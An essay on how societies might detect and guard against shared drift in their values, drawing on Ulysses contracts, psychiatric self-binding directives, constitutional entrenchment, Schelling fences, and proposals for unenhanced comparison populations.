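A good snapshot can establish that values moved, in which direction, and roughly how far. If it covers enough questions and countries, it can also show where they moved. The Bangladeshi surveys are strong evidence that people there became more favourable to army rule between 1996 and 2018, and similar surveys elsewhere could show whether people in neighbouring countries did too. Such a record would reveal a shared shift even if nobody noticed it at the time.

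The surveys cannot show whether the people of 1996 or those of 2018 judged army rule better. Most of the earlier respondents would have disapproved of the later answers. But many readers of the old Polish press would also have disapproved of today's views about Jews, and few people now would call that change corruption. The record does not contain the evidence needed to decide whether a particular disagreement with the past is a warning or a sign of progress, or whether earlier values should be binding at all.

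## Binding later judgment to earlier values

People can ignore an archive that conflicts with their current values unless someone has given it authority in advance. One way to give earlier values authority is a *Ulysses contract*, in which people bind themselves against choices they expect to make later, when their judgment is altered. Some psychiatric patients make these contracts, and constitutions bind societies in a partly similar way.

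### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The arrangement has four parts:

- The *binding* is whatever restrains the later self, in this case the ropes.
- The *trigger* is the condition under which the later self's wishes stop counting. For Ulysses, it is coming within earshot of the Sirens.
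- The *enforcer* is whoever holds the later self to the arrangement, which is the crew's job.
- The *way out* is how the binding ends. The crew untie Ulysses once the island is behind them.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates can know which Ulysses to trust. Much of the answer is that the wax in their ears kept their judgment independent of the song that had changed his. But the wax would also have kept them from hearing a good reason to untie him, such as a reef that only he had seen.

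In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster made the story of Ulysses tied to the mast a standard example of rational choice. He argued that people who know they will be weak can still get what they want by restricting themselves beforehand. For Elster, binding oneself required setting something in motion in the outside world, such as giving a friend the car keys rather than just resolving not to drive home drunk.

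Elster returned to the subject two decades later in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Its first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, says people may want protection from passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, as when someone plans to save money and then spends it each payday. They can protect themselves by removing an option, making it more expensive, delaying it, or avoiding learning that it exists. A delay often works against passion, because passions pass. It is much weaker against a lasting change in values, because the person will still want the same thing when the delay ends.

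By then Elster had come to doubt that constitutions were a form of self-binding. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster thought this was too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He noted that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, since he put wax in the rowers' ears when he had himself tied to the mast.

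### Why an earlier self should have a say

Derek Parfit's story of the young Russian socialist, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has all the parts of a Ulysses contract except a way for him to get out of it later. The Russian signs a document that will give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He can revoke the document only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he later begs her to agree. In middle age, he asks for her consent.

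Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel that the young man she had promised was gone, and that her husband could not release her on his behalf. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replied that the case was more complicated, and that Parfit's view might be much harder to live by than he allowed. One difficulty is that if the husband is too different from the young man to release his wife from her promise, it is unclear why her wedding vows should still bind her to him.

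Even if the wife in Parfit's story must keep her promise, that does not show that the young man's ideals were better. Suppose another young Russian fears that age will soften him, and makes his wife promise never to let him free his serfs. His request has the same form, but few people would want her to honour it. Much of the appeal of Parfit's story comes from the reader's sympathy with the first man's socialist ideals.

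The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a more general argument for deferring to the earlier self in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin supposed that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. He thought doctors should follow it. He argued that people have an interest in enjoying themselves but also have "critical interests", which come from their convictions about what makes their life good as a whole. Margo could no longer form such convictions, so in his view nothing had replaced her earlier decision.

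Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who had earlier criticised Ulysses contracts in psychiatry, disagreed. She argued that many people live day to day, without an overall plan for their lives. Those who sign directives may know little about living with dementia, and they cannot revise their decision if the experience turns out better than they feared. Dresser gave more weight to the patient the doctors could see, who was enjoying her life.

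Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about whether convictions that Margo no longer had could still determine what was good for her. But neither position gives much support to binding a society whose values have drifted. Its members could still form convictions about how to live, and on Dworkin's account a competent person's new decision replaces the old one. The middle-aged Russian could also claim that his new decision replaces his earlier one. Dresser's worry about ignorance of the future applies even more strongly to societies, since the people of 2026 know very little about life in 2126.

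### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

A *self-binding directive* lets someone consent in advance to compulsory treatment during a later mental health crisis. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, the person cannot revoke it in the circumstances they wrote it for. These directives suit conditions such as bipolar disorder, in which people may refuse help during an episode of mania or depression and later wish someone had insisted.

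The Netherlands, one of very few countries with a law on these directives, has allowed them since 2008 and revised its rules in 2020. The law, as published by the Dutch government, requires the patient and the clinician in charge of their care to write down when the patient should receive compulsory care, what kind, for how long at most, and when it must end. They also set an expiry date for the directive. An independent doctor or other approved expert must state whether the patient can reasonably weigh their own interests.

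In a crisis, a second psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge must authorise treatment (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*). Patients can change or withdraw the directive only by repeating the steps they took to make it, including the assessment of their capacity, so they cannot do either once illness has taken away their capacity to decide.

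Other countries give advance wishes different degrees of authority. In Germany, people can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and doctors must respect the refusal even if a court has committed the patient to hospital. Patients can revoke the refusal without any formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense, because a patient who wrongly drops a refusal merely accepts care. In Switzerland, once someone is in hospital involuntarily, doctors need only take the directive into account. How hard it should be to get out of an earlier commitment depends partly on how much harm someone could do by leaving it too easily, compared with being unable to leave.

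In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a 2017 survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 respondents with the diagnosis, 719 (77 percent) thought self-binding was a good idea. The researchers examined the reasons given by 565 respondents, and 411 of the 463 who favoured self-binding said that illness distorted their thinking. One described becoming convinced during episodes that suicidal thoughts were their true desires, and being extremely grateful afterwards not to have acted on them.

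Sixty-five of the 565 people rejected self-binding, and 26 of these argued that what a person thinks when unwell can still be valid. One said that mania made them happy and productive and helped them move forward in life, and doubted that any psychiatrist would accept this. Clinicians can observe that such a person is manic, but whether mania has made the person's life worse depends partly on what that person values.

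Fewer than 6 percent of the people Bipolar UK emailed completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. The question also began by telling respondents that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly recorded the opinions people hold in the state in which they would bind themselves. But many had experienced both states. Of the 565 who gave reasons, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 percent had experienced involuntary detention. They could look back on an episode after it had ended, whereas people whose values have drifted may never regain their earlier values.

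For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, nearly all with experience of enforceable directives. Patients and professionals valued earlier treatment and giving patients more say in it. Some said a directive could even prevent compulsory care, because reminding patients of what they had wanted persuaded them to accept help voluntarily.

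But they also described trouble with almost every part of the contract. One patient's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", which was hard to distinguish from the start of mania. Another patient's sister phoned to warn that the patient was becoming ill. The clinicians had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within weeks it was clear the sister was right. In one case, the outpatient team took a week to tell the hospital ward that a directive existed. In another, everyone including the court agreed that treatment should start at once, but authorisation still took longer than the three days it was supposed to. Van Melle and colleagues support a procedure in which a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

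These participants had chosen to use directives, so they probably viewed them more favourably than most patients would. Few Dutch patients have one. Researchers who conducted interviews in Germany, England and the Netherlands recommended secure digital storage so that clinicians could find directives in a crisis, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2023). *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews the arguments in 50 articles. King's College London reports that the researchers want pilot projects with capacity assessments and independent review.

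Nauta and Meynen, in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025), found that the wider Dutch law on compulsory care had created a lot of paperwork and had not yet reduced coercion. This is little evidence about directives specifically, since clinicians rarely use them. Most of the evidence so far is about what people think of directives, with little on whether patients who have one fare better.

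### When the enforcers have changed too

Clinicians can judge whether a psychiatric trigger has been met because the patient's episode does not impair their own judgment. They can compare the patient with other people, with their notes from when the patient was well, and with signs that the patient listed in advance, such as stopping medication. The sister could do this better than the clinicians because she had seen an earlier episode. If the enforcers are wrong, the patient can tell them after recovering.

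A shared shift removes most of these advantages. Suppose the Russian's wife had come to love the estate as much as her husband did. She might sincerely decide that the promise was youthful foolishness and that the young man would have agreed with her if he had known more. No one else in the household would remember the old ideals with sympathy.

Capacity assessments would not help either. People whose values have changed can usually reason as well as before, so they would pass any test of competence. Some proposed Ulysses contracts would bind such people anyway. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that others would enforce even though the patient was probably still legally competent. Gergel and colleagues call models that ignore capacity the most controversial kind, and most of their respondents seemed to assume that a directive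 would apply only after they had lost capacity.

If a society let competent people withdraw from its contract, as Dutch law does, the changed population could withdraw. If it did not, nobody could ever withdraw, and the result would be *lock-in*, a state in which people can no longer revise their values, whether good or bad.

A society could make its trigger easier to judge by tying it to observable facts. It might require an inquiry if more than a third of people told a survey that army rule was good, a threshold that Bangladesh crossed between 1996 and 2018. The survey could reveal this even if nobody felt anything was wrong. But somebody would still have to hold the inquiry, and officials who approved of army rule might find the old threshold absurd. Software or some other mechanism could enforce the rule automatically, whatever officials had come to believe, but it would enforce the founders'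 mistakes just as reliably.

### Constitutions and later generations

Philosophers compared constitutions with self-binding long before modern psychiatry. Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza's observation that laws could be so firmly established that even a king could not repeal them. Spinoza's example was the Persian monarchy in Daniel 6, where jealous officials persuade King Darius to ban prayer to anyone but himself for thirty days, knowing that Daniel will disobey. Darius tries to save Daniel but cannot change his own decree, and has to send him to the lions. The law bound the king, but the officials had designed it to destroy someone else, much as Seip would have expected.

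Modern constitutions bind later majorities in several ways. One is a *supermajority rule*, which requires more than a simple majority, often two thirds of the votes, to change certain laws. Suppose 30 percent of people want to abolish a right, and their share grows by one percentage point a year. They would reach a simple majority after 21 years and a two-thirds majority after 37. The rule gives the right's defenders 16 more years to persuade people, but if the shift continues, it only postpones the result. It would also delay a good change, such as the abolition of slavery, by 16 years if support grew at the same rate.

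A *delay* requires people to make the same decision more than once. Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A delay protects better against a sudden panic than against a gradual shift, because voters whose values have changed permanently will probably make the same decision again.

A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belonged to the living. A sunset clause limits the harm founders with bad values can do. The US Constitution shielded the slave trade from amendment until 1808, and Congress banned the import of enslaved people starting on the first day of that year. But a sunset clause also lets good protections expire if the people alive at the time no longer want them.

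An *entrenched clause* forbids some changes altogether. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, prohibits amendments that affect the division of the country into federal states, the states' basic role in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The people who drafted it had seen an ordinary supermajority rule fail. In March 1933, with the communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the hall, the German parliament voted by more than the required two thirds to let Hitler's government make laws without its consent.

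The Federal Constitutional Court enforces Article 79(3). Its judges come from the society they are supposed to restrain, and parliament and the federal states choose them. They may also interpret words such as "dignity" by the values of their time. In 1957 the court upheld the criminal ban on sex between men. In 2017 Germany opened marriage to same-sex couples, although the guarantee of dignity had not changed. Many people would call this moral progress, and it was possible partly because readers could reinterpret the fixed text. If all the judges' values had shifted for the worse, the same flexibility would let them interpret the text in ways that were corrupt by the founders' standard. Article 146 also provides a way out of these limits by letting the German people replace the Basic Law with a new constitution.

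Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that the Ulysses story is a poor analogy for such arrangements. Ulysses knows what he wants and fears a temporary loss of control. Citizens who disagree about rights have not lost control in this way, and they may still disagree after careful thought.

Waldron imagined someone torn between two religious views who settles on one, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key. Later her doubts return and she asks for the key back. If the friend refuses, he takes sides in her argument with herself. In the same way, an entrenched right gives lasting power to whichever side was stronger when the constitution was written. Waldron added that judges, unlike ropes, exercise judgment, so entrenchment moves a disputed decision from one group of people to another.

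Stephen Holmes had defended constitutional binding a decade earlier in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, which opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes replied that some restraints give people powers they would otherwise lack. A majority cannot form or express a view without rules for elections, and it cannot learn from its mistakes unless critics are free to speak. A generation that had to design these rules from scratch would have less time and ability to govern itself. By accepting inherited rules, one generation can also help keep the next one free to decide.

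Holmes's defence works best for rules that keep disagreement and revision possible. It gives much less support to rules that settle a moral question forever, which are Waldron's main target. Shared shifts in values are a problem for Waldron too, because he relies on continuing disagreement to check democratic decisions. If everyone's values have moved together, there may be little disagreement left on the matters that most need it.

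### Gandhi and the pills

A fixed limit can be better than deciding each step as it comes. Scott Alexander's blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will make him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he would still be extremely peaceful and could give the money to charity. The offer then repeats. The original Gandhi might think it safe to take five pills, but the Gandhi who decides about the sixth cares slightly less about pacifism. If each later Gandhi is willing to take another five, he will eventually become a killer.

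A numerical example shows how much a limit can help. Suppose Gandhi considers becoming *n* percent less reluctant to murder as bad as losing *n*²/10 million dollars. By his own values, the first few pills then do little harm, but each pill does more harm than the one before.

| Pills taken | Money received ($ million) | Moral cost to the original Gandhi | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
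| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The original Gandhi does best by stopping at five pills. But if each later Gandhi measures the moral harm relative to his own current values, he will see the same gain of 2.5 in taking another five. After twenty rounds, the successive Gandhis will have counted a total gain of 50, while the original would count a loss of 900. A limit of five prevents this, though any limit from one to nine would leave the original Gandhi better off than taking none.

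The limit needs an enforcer, so Alexander suggests that Gandhi give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. A limit also works better if it stands out from the alternatives, as a *Schelling point* does. Alexander gives the example of playing a computer game late at night. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at ten past they seem worth it again. Someone who has settled on midnight in advance can see the choice as stopping then or playing until dawn, because no later time is as natural a place to stop.

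Small steps can also remove the people who would have defended a limit. Alexander imagines a country where 49 percent of people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small faiths have 1 percent each. The believers can outvote the atheists if they stay together. But if they let the government ban three faiths they dislike, and the followers of those faiths drop out of politics, the remaining believers make up only 48 percent and the atheists can outvote them. A rule against banning any religion would have protected all the faiths, but only if the believers had defended it from the start.

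These examples assume that the starting values deserve protection. By the same calculation, a slaveholder whose pills each made him 1 percent less willing to own people would stop at five, and his friend would be helping him remain a slaveholder. If Gandhi's friend were taking the pills too, he would be little help, because by the fifth pill both of them would find a limit of ten reasonable.

### Pinning limits to the values of 2026

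A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* worried that even a careful reflection process might lead to values that would be terrible if people pursued them without restraint. The commenter thought it would be safer not to pursue any set of values too hard, and to begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. In what the commenter called an even more controversial version, humanity would commit in advance to measuring this restraint against its values as of 2026. The commenter reasoned that if almost everyone later adopts values that the people of 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology has probably taken over.

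The proposal addresses the weakness of step-by-step judgment in Dearnaley's story of gradual gene editing. A comparison with 2026 would show the total change, and a rule that became stricter as that change grew would provide the pull towards the starting point that Dearnaley thought necessary. The trigger is also fairly permissive, because later people could hold values that people in 2026 would merely find odd.

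The main objection, which the commenter also raised, is that past civilisations that had done the same would probably have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives to their husbands. The commenter therefore said the idea "clearly needs some work".

In 1958, 4 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94 percent did. Under a limit tied to American values of 1958, this change might well have counted as a sign that an ideology had taken over. People in 1958 could have said that they had already corrected most of their serious errors, but they would have been judging by the values in question. The same problem applies to anyone who says this about 2026.

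A better argument for choosing 2026 is that advanced AI and genetic editing may soon make changes faster and harder to reverse. That would justify some caution now even if present values are not unusually good. It would also make the date less arbitrary, since a limit set before large-scale editing of human nature would be easier to recognise and defend than one set halfway through.

The proposal also doesn't specify the parts of the contract. Archived surveys could record some of what people valued in 2026, but few cover what people would hate in a world they have not seen. People in 2026 also disagree about religion, sex, animals and the role of the state. If the limit excluded only what nearly all of them would hate, it might permit every step in Dearnaley's story until very late. If it excluded whatever a large minority would hate, it would probably rule out changes most people already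 want.

When society reaches the limit, a permanent veto would lock in any mistake made in 2026. A public inquiry and a ten-year delay would do less damage, especially if the limit applied only to irreversible steps and expired unless people renewed it. But a population whose values had changed could wait out the delay, and it would have no reason of its own to renew a limit it considered outdated. Even a temporary restriction can seriously harm the people it affects. A ten-year delay on interracial marriage, for example, would have kept many couples from marrying while the country reconsidered.

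### Binding content or binding procedures

Societies can avoid some of these costs by constraining how people revise their values but not which values they adopt. They might require that dissenters can speak, governments can lose elections, records stay unaltered, and no generation takes certain irreversible steps without a long public debate. Such rules would have left Americans free to change their minds about marriage. They would also suit the untidy kind of long reflection that Toby Ord prefers.

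But a procedure works the same way whether or not the people using it have corrupted values. If every voter has come to approve of cruelty, free elections will produce cruel laws. A constitutional ban on cruelty could stop them, but only if the founders thought to include it and the enforcers still understand it as the founders did. Binding people to specific content therefore protects against particular dangers that were foreseen, while binding them to procedures mainly preserves the chance to correct for dangers that were missed.

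Procedures also contain values. A rule that the people must approve every change depends on who counts as the people. The American founders left that largely to the states, most of which barred women and all enslaved people from voting, so those with the strongest reasons to object had no formal way to do so. In 1861, shortly before the Civil War, two thirds of each house of Congress followed the ordinary procedure and approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. If enough had, the procedure for revising the Constitution would have been used to prevent revision on the question where the country most needed it.

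A society could respond by making little permanent except the conditions for changing its mind. Article 79(3) partly does this by protecting democracy from amendment, though it also protects dignity and the federal states. This rule would have blocked the German vote of 1933 if anyone had been willing to enforce it. A rule against making policies unamendable would have blocked the American amendment of 1861. Neither rule would require later generations to share the founders' views on religion or marriage.

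Even a commitment this narrow depends on someone who can tell when others are breaking it and still cares. Wax was enough to keep Ulysses' crew from hearing the Sirens' song, but a society would need people who had not been exposed to whatever was changing everyone else.

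## Keeping an unenhanced population for comparison

One way to keep some evaluators free of a shared corruption is for part of the population to go without a technology that may alter values, such as gene editing, brain implants or constant AI advice. If the people who use it come to approve of something that the others find appalling, both groups learn that they have a disagreement to investigate. Unlike an archive, a living population can answer questions that nobody thought to ask in 2026.

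This proposal seems to exist only in scattered remarks. The physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), imagined that scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of humanity, might remake their bodies and settle in space. The rest would keep the Earth, which might become a "human zoo", managed so cleverly that its inhabitants did not know they were there for observation and experiment. Bernal did not suggest that the altered scientists might use the zoo to check their own values. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Living with AGI* comes closer, suggesting that a powerful AI could keep several separate human groups as "parallel experiments in long-term stability", partly to protect against cultural or genetic drift.

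### What a control group can isolate

Medical researchers give a drug to one group and withhold it from another because patients may recover for other reasons. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe similar safeguards for testing techniques meant to improve performance. Researchers should measure people before and after, compare an experimental group with a control group, and rule out other explanations. Assigning people to the groups at random helps rule these out because it makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment.

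Suppose people's concern for strangers averages 7 out of 10 in 2026. By 2046, an implant has lowered its users' concern by 2 points, and something else, perhaps a long recession, has lowered everyone's by 1 point. The implant may also have affected people who don't have one, through its users' books, laws and conversation.

| Share of the implant's effect that spreads to non-users | Users in 2046 | Non-users in 2046 | Apparent effect of the implant |
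|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Half | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| All | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If *T* is the implant's effect, *C* is the change from other causes, and *k* is the share of *T* that spreads to non-users, then users change by *T* + *C* and non-users by *kT* + *C*. Subtracting the non-users' change from the users' change leaves (1 − *k*)*T*.

Subtracting the non-users' change from the users' change removes the effect of the recession, as an experimenter testing the implant would want. But it also hides any other shift that affected both groups equally. Comparing the non-users of 2046 with a survey from 2026 would reveal such a shift, so a comparison population is most useful alongside an archive.

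### Volunteers, contact and dependence

People who refuse an implant probably differ from those who accept one. They may be more religious, more suspicious of the government or poorer. Measuring both groups' values beforehand corrects for differences that stay constant, but not for refusers whose values were already changing differently. Random assignment would solve this, but few people would let a lottery decide whether they ever alter their brains. They might accept a lottery for places in a queue, with those still waiting as the control group. That comparison would end once everyone in the queue had an implant, and a slow drift in values might take generations to show.

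Contact with the changed majority is harder to prevent. In his comment, *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, Dearnaley predicted that it would become increasingly difficult to work out what people would have valued if AI had never existed. An unenhanced community is an attempt to find out by experiment. But Dearnaley pointed out elsewhere that even chess programs changed people's attitudes to chess, and more capable systems will affect much more. He also noted that a society that banned AI would be unusually wary of risk, so its values would not show what everyone else's would have been.

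Isolating the community would reduce contact, but isolated people change too. A participant in the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition* argued that without certain strong competitive pressures, societies can quickly backslide or drift at random in how they reason and what they accept as evidence. If a gap opened between the isolated group and the majority, evaluators would have the same problem as with the kilogram and its copies, because they could not tell from the gap which group had changed.

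Most unenhanced people would also depend on the majority for medicine, trade and defence. They might hesitate to criticise a majority that could close their hospital, or they might resent it and condemn everything it did. Bernal thought that rulers with enough knowledge of psychology could keep the masses docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom". Approval from people kept docile in this way would not count as evidence.

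### A moving definition of "unenhanced"

In the short story *Baseline Drift*, published by Asimov Press, Kaas (2026) imagines how an unenhanced population could disappear without anyone deciding to end it. In 2053, an Institute for Human Reference opens to define the ordinary human body. In 2000, "ordinary" meant having an average way of life, no diagnosed disease and no ongoing treatment. By 2030 it meant having no experimental therapies or known gene edits, and by 2053 it no longer has any meaning.

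An analyst at the institute notices that the "unmodified" people in one study are improving faster than those taking drugs meant to sharpen thinking. Fortified food, cleaner air and lighting tuned to the body clock have been changing the unmodified group for most of their lives, but nobody recorded these as interventions. Advertisements for unmodified volunteers attract conspiracy theorists and survivalists, but none of them qualifies because their water, too, is cleaner than it used to be.

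The story is fiction and concerns health, but the definition of enhancement could shift in the same way for values if people counted a technology as an enhancement only while it was new. Giving members a fixed, dated list of technologies to forgo, instead of asking them to stay "natural", would help. Amish communities, which stay apart for reasons of their own, already weigh technologies one by one, and The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* notes that these communities interpret their rules somewhat differently. In Kaas's story, doctors eventually abandon any common standard and compare each patient with their own earlier state. A slow drift in values would be hard to detect this way, just as it would be hard to detect by comparison with last year's opinion poll.

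### Judges who know both conditions

Unenhanced people might also object to something only because they do not understand it. Vaccari (2019) argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman* that posthuman life is unintelligible to people now, so it cannot give them a moral reason to pursue it. If so, they have no better grounds for condemning it. People who cannot follow their enhanced neighbours' reasons cannot tell whether those neighbours have been corrupted or have understood something new.

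John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) offers a reason to side with the enhanced. Mill held that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all of those who have experienced both. A fool may think his life better than that of Socrates, but he has experienced only his own. Adults who received an implant after growing up without one have experienced both conditions, unlike their unenhanced neighbours.

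But the change may have biased people who have known both conditions, just as heroin can bias an addict who remembers life before it. Mill partly anticipated this when he wrote that people can lose their capacity for the higher pleasures through disuse, and then turn to lower ones because they can no longer enjoy anything else. By his standard, a competent judge must still be able to appreciate both. A woman whose implant has made ordinary friendship dull may therefore not qualify, even if she remembers her old friendships perfectly. If her children have implants from birth, they will never have known life without one, so there could be no competent judges left within a generation.

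A reversible enhancement would allow a better test. People could use it for a year, stop for a year, and say at the end of each year which condition they preferred. If they always preferred the condition they were in, their preferences would show little about which was better. If they preferred the enhancement in both years, that would be stronger evidence that it was better, although withdrawal can make people want a drug back. This test can't be used for permanent changes, such as edits to an embryo's genes.

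### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people have reason to refuse some enhancements even if they would be glad of them afterwards. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar accepts moderate enhancement, up to roughly the best that humans can do now, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. Agar thinks some experiences and ways of life are properly valuable to one species and may be worthless to another. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace humans with unemotional "pod people", who are content and want to convert everyone else. Agar says it would be a mistake for a human to become a pod person, though he does not claim that being one is objectively bad.

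He sees a similar danger in a great increase in intelligence. If only one partner in a couple has the enhancement, that partner may get bored with the pastimes they shared, and the two may relate to each other like an adult and a child. If both have it, their interests may diverge. And since a further improvement would always be available, they might never reach the fairly settled values that adults now have.

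Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, thinks the appeal to species is unnecessary. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, although ruthless capitalism is not inhuman. She has reason to resist because her present values matter so much to her. This version of the argument is stronger for some people than for others, and a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

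Davies also doubts Agar's predictions. A music lover who outgrew Bach would probably still love music, and unequally enhanced partners could still enjoy food, sex, sport and travel together. People also don't have to keep improving forever, just as people walking along an endless beach that keeps getting slightly better can decide to stop and sit down.

Davies accepts that radical cognitive enhancement could cause people to lose relationships they treasure, and that the loss may be serious even if it is gradual. He imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics and slowly drift into a marriage of convenience. They come to think their early love was naive and do not regret how things turned out. Davies thinks if they had foreseen this at the beginning, they would have had strong reasons to resist it.

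Davies finds the argument much weaker for treatments that stop ageing. Agar predicted that people with centuries of life to lose would avoid even the small risk of driving to the cinema. Davies replies that people seldom weigh small risks so strictly, and that these treatments would not threaten their core motivations in the way that cognitive enhancement might.

A comparison population would be a good way to test such predictions. Researchers could follow couples with and without an enhancement and see how many stayed together, or find out whether people who had stopped ageing still went to the cinema. They could not learn from this whether a relationship that now bored someone had been worth keeping. If Agar is right about species, each group might even be right about what is valuable for its own members. The unenhanced would then represent the earlier self's standard, but that standard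 would not apply to the enhanced.

Blackford questions whether human values favour staying human, since people in many societies may naturally resent their limits. He adds that earlier generations might have prevented the decline of many sexual taboos if they had foreseen it. But he advises caution because nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement. People considering it can't learn from others what it is like, as they could if they were considering becoming a parent or a doctor. He recommends moderate steps with a review after each. If everyone had taken the latest step, the reviewers would all share any change it had made to their values, like Gandhi deciding on his next pill, so it would help to include some people who had not taken it.

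### Evolved human nature as an anchor

Dearnaley tentatively proposes using human instincts as a fixed point for values as culture changes. He assumes that the genes behind those instincts have changed little in about 300,000 years. Under his proposal, a superintelligent AI would serve people's current values. Where these left a choice open, it would follow the tastes and moral feelings that natural selection gave humans, such as a fondness for happy children, kittens and gardens.

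If "human nature" means whatever genes people have at the time, genetic engineering would move this anchor. People could edit out their fondness for kittens, and the AI would stop taking that fondness into account. If "human nature" means the genes of the 2020s, the anchor stays fixed, but people of the 2020s gain what Dearnaley calls a posthumous veto over their descendants.

As a compromise, Dearnaley would let human nature change, but only in ways that left people no less adapted to living with Stone Age technology in some natural environment. He had already argued that keeping people able to live this way would be prudent, so that survivors could rebuild if civilisation collapsed. The condition would rule out most changes to values made through brain implants.

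His examples could lead to strange results. The edit that limits people's readiness to dehumanise their enemies would be valid, because he expects people with the edit to outcompete those without it. Removing psychopathy would not be valid, because psychopaths could evolve again and exploit everyone else. The AI would therefore have to keep counting what psychopaths would have wanted, even after none were left.

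A trait's survival is also poor evidence that it is good, since a gene for cruelty to outsiders might survive too. And comparison with an unenhanced population would not detect purely cultural corruption. Slaveholders and abolitionists had much the same genes, so human nature alone cannot explain why one group was right.

Inferring values from a stored genome is also hard, because values depend on upbringing too. Dearnaley considered treating a hunter-gatherer childhood as the natural one, but hunter-gatherer cultures differ widely, and their members would have had no experience of most modern choices. Someone would have to raise children with the old genes to learn how such people would judge the modern world.

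### The people kept as a standard

Scientists in *Baseline Drift* propose creating an unenhanced comparison group by raising children from archived embryos in sealed environments on pre-industrial diets. Ethicists object, someone leaks the plan and the project closes. A less extreme version would still raise the problem of consent. Adults can volunteer to forgo a technology themselves, but forgoing it on behalf of their children closes off some of the children's choices. Parents who enhance a child also choose for that child, and either choice may be irreversible. Dearnaley thinks, for example, that an edit against psychopathy would probably do little for an adult whose brain had already developed.

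Letting members of the unenhanced population leave when they grow up would respect their wishes but bias the comparison, because in every generation the people most content with the old way of life would be the ones who stayed. Forbidding them to leave would keep the sample intact, but it would also imprison them.

Consent also conflicts with independence. To make an informed choice, members would have to learn a good deal about the enhanced life they were giving up. Bernal's zoo avoids this exposure by keeping its inhabitants ignorant, so none of them has agreed to be there.

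If the technology prevented disease or lengthened life, the people kept unenhanced for comparison would suffer and die earlier for the benefit of others. The majority could offer them every treatment that didn't change their values, but a treatment's health benefits can't always be separated from its effects on values. Ozempic, for instance, works partly by changing how much people want to eat.

The unenhanced would also have little power to protect themselves. Bernal suggested that if enhanced and unenhanced people shared a world, the better organised might reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. Blackford worries that the two groups might not feel the spontaneous empathy for each other that humans now widely feel. A veto over new technologies would give the unenhanced some protection and their judgment some authority, but it would also let a small,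 self-selected group govern everyone else. Guaranteed medical care and rights to leave and to a public hearing would be less dangerous, but the safety of the unenhanced would then depend on the enhanced majority continuing to think that it owed them these things.

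## Running several independent processes of reflection

Another option, besides keeping a comparison population unchanged, is to let several groups change separately. Each group would go through its own reflection process and learn what the others had concluded only after finishing. The others could then object if one group went wrong, and if all the groups reached the same conclusion, their agreement might be evidence for it.

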